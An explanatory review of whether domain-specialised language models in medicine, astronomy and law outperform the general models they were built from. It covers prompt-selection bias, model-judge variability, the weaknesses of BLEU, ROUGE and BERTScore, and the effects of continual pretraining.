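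A specialized model can also beat its parent because it is better at giving answers in the expected form. Without examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B beat its parent, the base version of Llama 2, on seven of the eight clinical-note datasets. The base version had not been trained to answer questions, while Clinical-Camel's training included conversations. When the prompt included three examples of the task, Clinical-Camel won on none of the three datasets tested and lost on two.

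Jeong and colleagues used LoRA to tune both models in each pair on a dataset's own training questions (last two rows of the table). The medical models never lost on exam-style questions, but their average lead was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, nine in ten comparisons were ties. Medical pretraining had helped the models learn exam questions slightly better, but it had barely helped them learn to read clinical notes.

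### How a shared prompt produces false gains

Developers often test a new model and its parent with the same prompt, but this may not compare them fairly because models react differently to small changes in wording and layout. On a set of clinical knowledge questions, the best format for Clinical-Camel-70B introduced each question with "Question" between pairs of asterisks, while the best one for Llama 2 put three hash signs before the word. The instructions were otherwise identical, although the best worked examples could also differ.

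Suppose two models are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of two points. The best of 110 unrelated prompts will typically be about five points better than average. If a developer chooses that prompt for the first model and also uses it to test the second, for which it is an average prompt, the first will seem to lead by about five points.

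Jeong and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. When they chose the prompt to suit Clinical-Camel-70B alone, its win rate on exam-style questions with examples in the prompt rose from 0 to 54.5 per cent, and its loss rate fell from 36.4 per cent to 0. When they did the same for all the medical models and also dropped the statistical test, the win rate on exam-style questions without examples rose from 9.0 to 74.2 per cent. Part of that rise is automatic, because without ties two equal models would each win about half the time. But the medical models lost more often than they won on a fair test, so a developer who reported that they won three quarters of comparisons would still give a very misleading picture.

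### AstroSage on recall and on olympiad problems

In astronomy, specialist training has had a clearer benefit. To make AstroSage 70B, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025, *AstroMLab 4*) continued pretraining the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on about 250,000 research preprints, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some textbooks, mixed with ordinary web text to limit forgetting. They then tuned it on instructions, less than a third of which were about astronomy. Finally, they combined its weights with those of Meta's assistant version, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, in proportions of 85 to 15.

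AstroSage 70B scored 89.0 per cent on 3,846 multiple-choice questions based on review articles that had been kept out of its training. Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.5 per cent, and OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.2 scored 89.4. Most models did no better when they reasoned at length, probably because the questions mainly test recall.

In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested AstroSage and other models on harder questions, 204 text-only problems from the American astronomy olympiad that require worked answers. One problem is to find the radius of an "atom" in which only gravity holds an electron to a neutron. GPT-5 graded each answer against a reference solution, giving 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. The table shows each model's average as a percentage, beside its multiple-choice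 score.

| Model | Multiple choice | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B | 89.0 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.0 | 32.8 |
| AstroSage 8B | 81.9 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 12.0 |

Better recall of astronomy evidently did not make up for weaker problem-solving. GPT-OSS 120B, an open general model from OpenAI, scored lower than AstroSage 70B on recall but almost twice as high on the olympiad problems, where the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 70.8 per cent. AstroSage 8B scored nearly seven points higher than Llama 3 8B Instruct on recall but slightly lower on the problems. Another specialist, AstroLLaMA 3 8B, scored 8.3 per cent.

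These comparisons differ in how well they isolate the effect of specialist training. AstroSage 70B and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct come closest to a matched pair because they have the same size and pretraining. But AstroSage's seven-point lead may come as much from general training as from astronomy, since the largest part of its tuning data was a general Nvidia collection that included worked reasoning in maths, science and code. Lama and colleagues also used a version of AstroSage dated five months after the one de Haan and colleagues describe, so its training may have differed.

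The size of the lead is also uncertain. It is 15 points of credit out of 204, and the margin of error on the difference could be as large as nine percentage points if the two scores came from separate samples. A problem-by-problem comparison would probably narrow that margin.

The choice of parent matters even more for the smaller model. Lama and colleagues report that AstroSage 8B scored 8.3 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, the untuned base model, which scored only 1.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would have been a fairer comparison, but they did not test it. The older Llama 3 8B Instruct scored higher than AstroSage 8B, though by only four points of credit, which could easily be chance.

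GPT-5.5's lead is poor evidence against specialist training, as Lama and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has given GPT-5.5 the same astronomy training and compared the two versions. All the specialists were built on Llama models released in 2024, and general models have improved greatly since then. GPT-OSS 20B matched AstroSage 70B with less than a third of the parameters, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. Someone choosing a model today may well do better with a newer general model than with a specialist built on an older one.

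### Why word-overlap scores misled

Before model judges became common, researchers often graded written answers by counting the words they shared with a reference answer. One such score, BLEU, is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four. B lowers the score of an answer that is shorter than the reference.

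BLEU can give misleading scores on the "gravitational atom" problem, where the correct radius is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ metres. An answer that copied the reference solution word for word but ended with 10²⁶ metres would score close to 1, while a correct derivation with different symbols and phrasing might score almost 0.

Across Lama and colleagues' models, BLEU had a correlation of −0.60 with judged correctness, so models that shared more wording with the reference tended to be wrong more often. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had the highest BLEU score, and AstroLLaMA 3 8B beat GPT-5.5. But every score was between 0.011 and 0.023, so the correlation depends on tiny differences. It also seems to reflect differences in writing style between model families. Among the four general Llama models, the two that solved the most problems also had the highest BLEU scores.

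Other scores were little better as substitutes for checking the answer. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, correlated at 0.68 with judged correctness. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, correlated at −0.11.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) found a more serious failure of BERTScore. Models had to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. In one condition, the researchers reversed the factual claims in the abstracts they supplied, and every model turned the false claims into a false conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash's BERTScore fell only from 0.855 with the true abstracts to 0.845 with the reversed ones, while its score from a panel of three model judges fell from 3.16 to 1.01 out of 5.

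On samples of 20 conclusions, the judges' scores correlated at 0.65 to 0.81 with those of people trained in pharmacy, biology or biomedical science, but scores for a single conclusion could differ by more than a point. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) also replaced overlap scores with model judges in *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks. They noticed that some judges had enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. This may make grading fairer, but it also makes the result depend on whether the judge's medical knowledge is correct.

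Some of the astronomy scores changed considerably with the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded five of the models, AstroSage 70B rose from 33.3 to 36.3 per cent, but GPT-OSS 20B rose from 32.8 to 48.8, which put the general model 12 points ahead instead of level. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B each moved by less than two points. Lama and colleagues did not have Claude regrade Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the general model most closely related to AstroSage, so AstroSage's lead over it is based on one judge's scores.

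### Newer medical models

Recent medical models have done better than the ones Jeong and colleagues studied. In *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues tested six, including Google's MedGemma models, and found that they beat their general counterparts on nearly all the benchmarks. Better training may be one reason, but grading probably contributed too. Warner and colleagues found that medical models were especially likely to ignore instructions about format, so they wrote a grading program that accepted a correct answer in several forms, while Jeong and colleagues' main tests used a stricter one. Some of the pairs in *Medmarks* also compared a medical model trained for reasoning with a general one that wasn't, so the medical data may not account for all of the improvement.

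Other studies of MedGemma suggest that small models benefit more from medical training than large ones. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compares MedGemma with Google's general model, Gemma 3. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma diagnosed patients more accurately than Gemma 3 in most specialties, with the largest gain in kidney medicine. The 27-billion-parameter version did better in some specialties but had no advantage in kidney medicine, neurology or radiology.

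In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), the small MedGemma model scored about 17 per cent higher than its parent after medical training, and BioMed-R1-8B scored about 20 per cent higher than its own parent. Yet Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average. Specialist medical models also scored below general open models on *LiveMedBench* (2026), which uses newly collected cases to avoid questions that models may have seen in training. A specialist model can therefore improve on its parent and still score below a better general model.

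*MedMeta* tests medical knowledge separately from the ability to use evidence. When models had only the title of a meta-analysis and what they had learned in training, the judges gave the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma 2.17 out of 5 and Gemma 1.77. With the abstracts of all the original studies, the scores were 2.72 and 2.58. That difference was no longer statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.054), so MedGemma may still have a small advantage. The abstracts mattered more than medical training, since Gemma with the abstracts scored higher than MedGemma without them.

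A model tuned for a field can also do worse than a general model on that field's vocabulary. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version tuned on medical data. When choosing the definition of a medical term from five options, the general model scored 76.1 per cent and UltraMedical 74.1, a difference small enough to be chance. When deciding whether a term in a patient's record was jargon that an ordinary reader would not understand, the general model scored 58.8 per cent and UltraMedical 53.1, where guessing would score 50.

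On 368 of the jargon questions, only UltraMedical was wrong, and in 367 of those it labelled ordinary terms such as "tablet" and "addiction" as jargon. It was also overconfident. Keng and Sun measured how much each part of the network contributed directly to the answers and found that largely the same parts mattered in both models. When they used practice questions to adjust the weight of each part's contribution, UltraMedical's score rose to 56.1 per cent, which suggests that tuning did more to bias the model towards answering "jargon" than to erase its knowledge.

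Keng and Sun compared only one pair of models and could not separate the effect of the medical data from other features of UltraMedical's training. They also seem to have used the same prompts for both. The problem that Jeong and colleagues identified can favor either model, and a prompt chosen for UltraMedical might have reduced its bias.

### Sounding like a doctor before knowing more

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of eight Qwen assistants, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. At 18 points in each run, they averaged the new weights with the original ones and tested the resulting model. The averaging helped preserve the ability to follow instructions.

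Multiple-choice questions measured the models' knowledge, and GPT-5-mini compared their written answers with those of the general models they came from. GPT-5-mini's preference for the new models reached 90 per cent of its final gain after a median of 1.7 billion training tokens, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. Ratings for clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early, but ratings for factual accuracy kept rising until the end. Models could therefore sound like medical experts well before they had learned most of what they could learn from the text. However, only six models had curves clear enough for a direct comparison, and the difference in speed was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

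The final models did less well on HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. Only two of the eight scored higher than their parents, and they were the two with the clearest gains in multiple choice. The larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose only from about 0.155 to 0.18 out of 1. Three of the four Qwen3 models scored lower than their parents. The researchers used 180 conversations, mostly machine-translated into German, so small changes may be noise.

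The judged comparisons look much more favourable. Qwen2.5-7B's preference score against the general Qwen2.5-14B, a model twice its size, rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. In earlier work by the same group, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), German medical training increased a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against a 24-billion-parameter general model about 3.5-fold. The training also made the model wordier and sometimes caused it to mix languages. Model judges can favour longer answers, so some of those wins may not reflect medically better answers.

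### Why the extra training often adds little

One explanation is that the general model had already been trained on the material. Jeong and colleagues point out that public collections used for general pretraining often include PubMed articles, so medical training may repeat them. If so, newer general models should gain less from medical training, and some results suggest that they do. After fine-tuning on exam-style questions, the medical models built on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters beat the general models they came from in 75 per cent of comparisons, while the one built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did so in 25 per cent.

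But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 had probably already been trained on many of the astronomy preprints that de Haan and colleagues used, and its recall score still rose by more than six points. Training on the same facts again can evidently make them easier to retrieve. Parent models may also have been trained on less of a field's literature in other languages. Doll and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Malaquias Junior and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. The specialized models outperformed their parents at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with no sign that the larger models benefited less.

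The training text may also be too different from the task. Research articles state facts in full sentences, whereas clinical notes are full of abbreviations, fragments and errors. This difference fits Jeong and colleagues' finding that medical training gave models a small advantage on exam questions but not on notes. A mismatch between text and task fits the astronomy results even better. A preprint may state the formula that a problem needs, but reading it gives a model little practice at choosing the formula, rearranging it and keeping track of units. Lama and colleagues read a selection of wrong answers and found that some began with the right physical relation but left the derivation unfinished or made a numerical mistake.

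In *LawInstruct*, Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tuned Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, and tested it on the 162 legal tasks in LegalBench. Tuning on general instructions raised its score from 48.3 to 56 per cent, and tuning on an equal mixture of general and legal instructions raised it to 59.1. Tuning on legal instructions alone lowered the score, possibly because they were worded differently from the instructions the model already knew. Most of the mixed run's improvement could therefore have come without any legal data, but anyone comparing that model only with its parent would have attributed all of the improvement to specialisation.

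Niklaus and colleagues also found that further pretraining on legal text before tuning helped only the smallest of four models. Their largest reported gain, 28 points for the 11-billion-parameter model, is doubtful. They measured the model at 31.3 per cent before legal tuning, but they also quote an earlier result of 60.1 per cent for the same model, slightly above its score after legal tuning.

The third explanation is that specialist training damages abilities the general model had. Shi and colleagues' experiments with short answers showed that it can, but much of the evidence here suggests milder damage. Many of the medical models' losses disappeared when they only had to choose a letter, and after fine-tuning on clinical notes they lost fewer than 3 per cent of comparisons. A model that had lost the ability to interpret notes would probably not have recovered so fully, although fine-tuning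 could also have retaught the skill. Doll and colleagues found no severe forgetting on general tests, perhaps because they averaged the new weights with the old.

The weak olympiad scores of the smaller astronomy models also don't show that their training damaged them. AstroSage 8B started from a base model, so it had no assistant's problem-solving skills to lose. Meta had given Llama 3 8B Instruct extensive further training, while AstroSage 8B had different and perhaps less effective tuning. To find out whether astronomy text helps or harms, researchers would have to train one copy of a base model on extra astronomy text and another on an equal amount of general text, then tune both in the same way.
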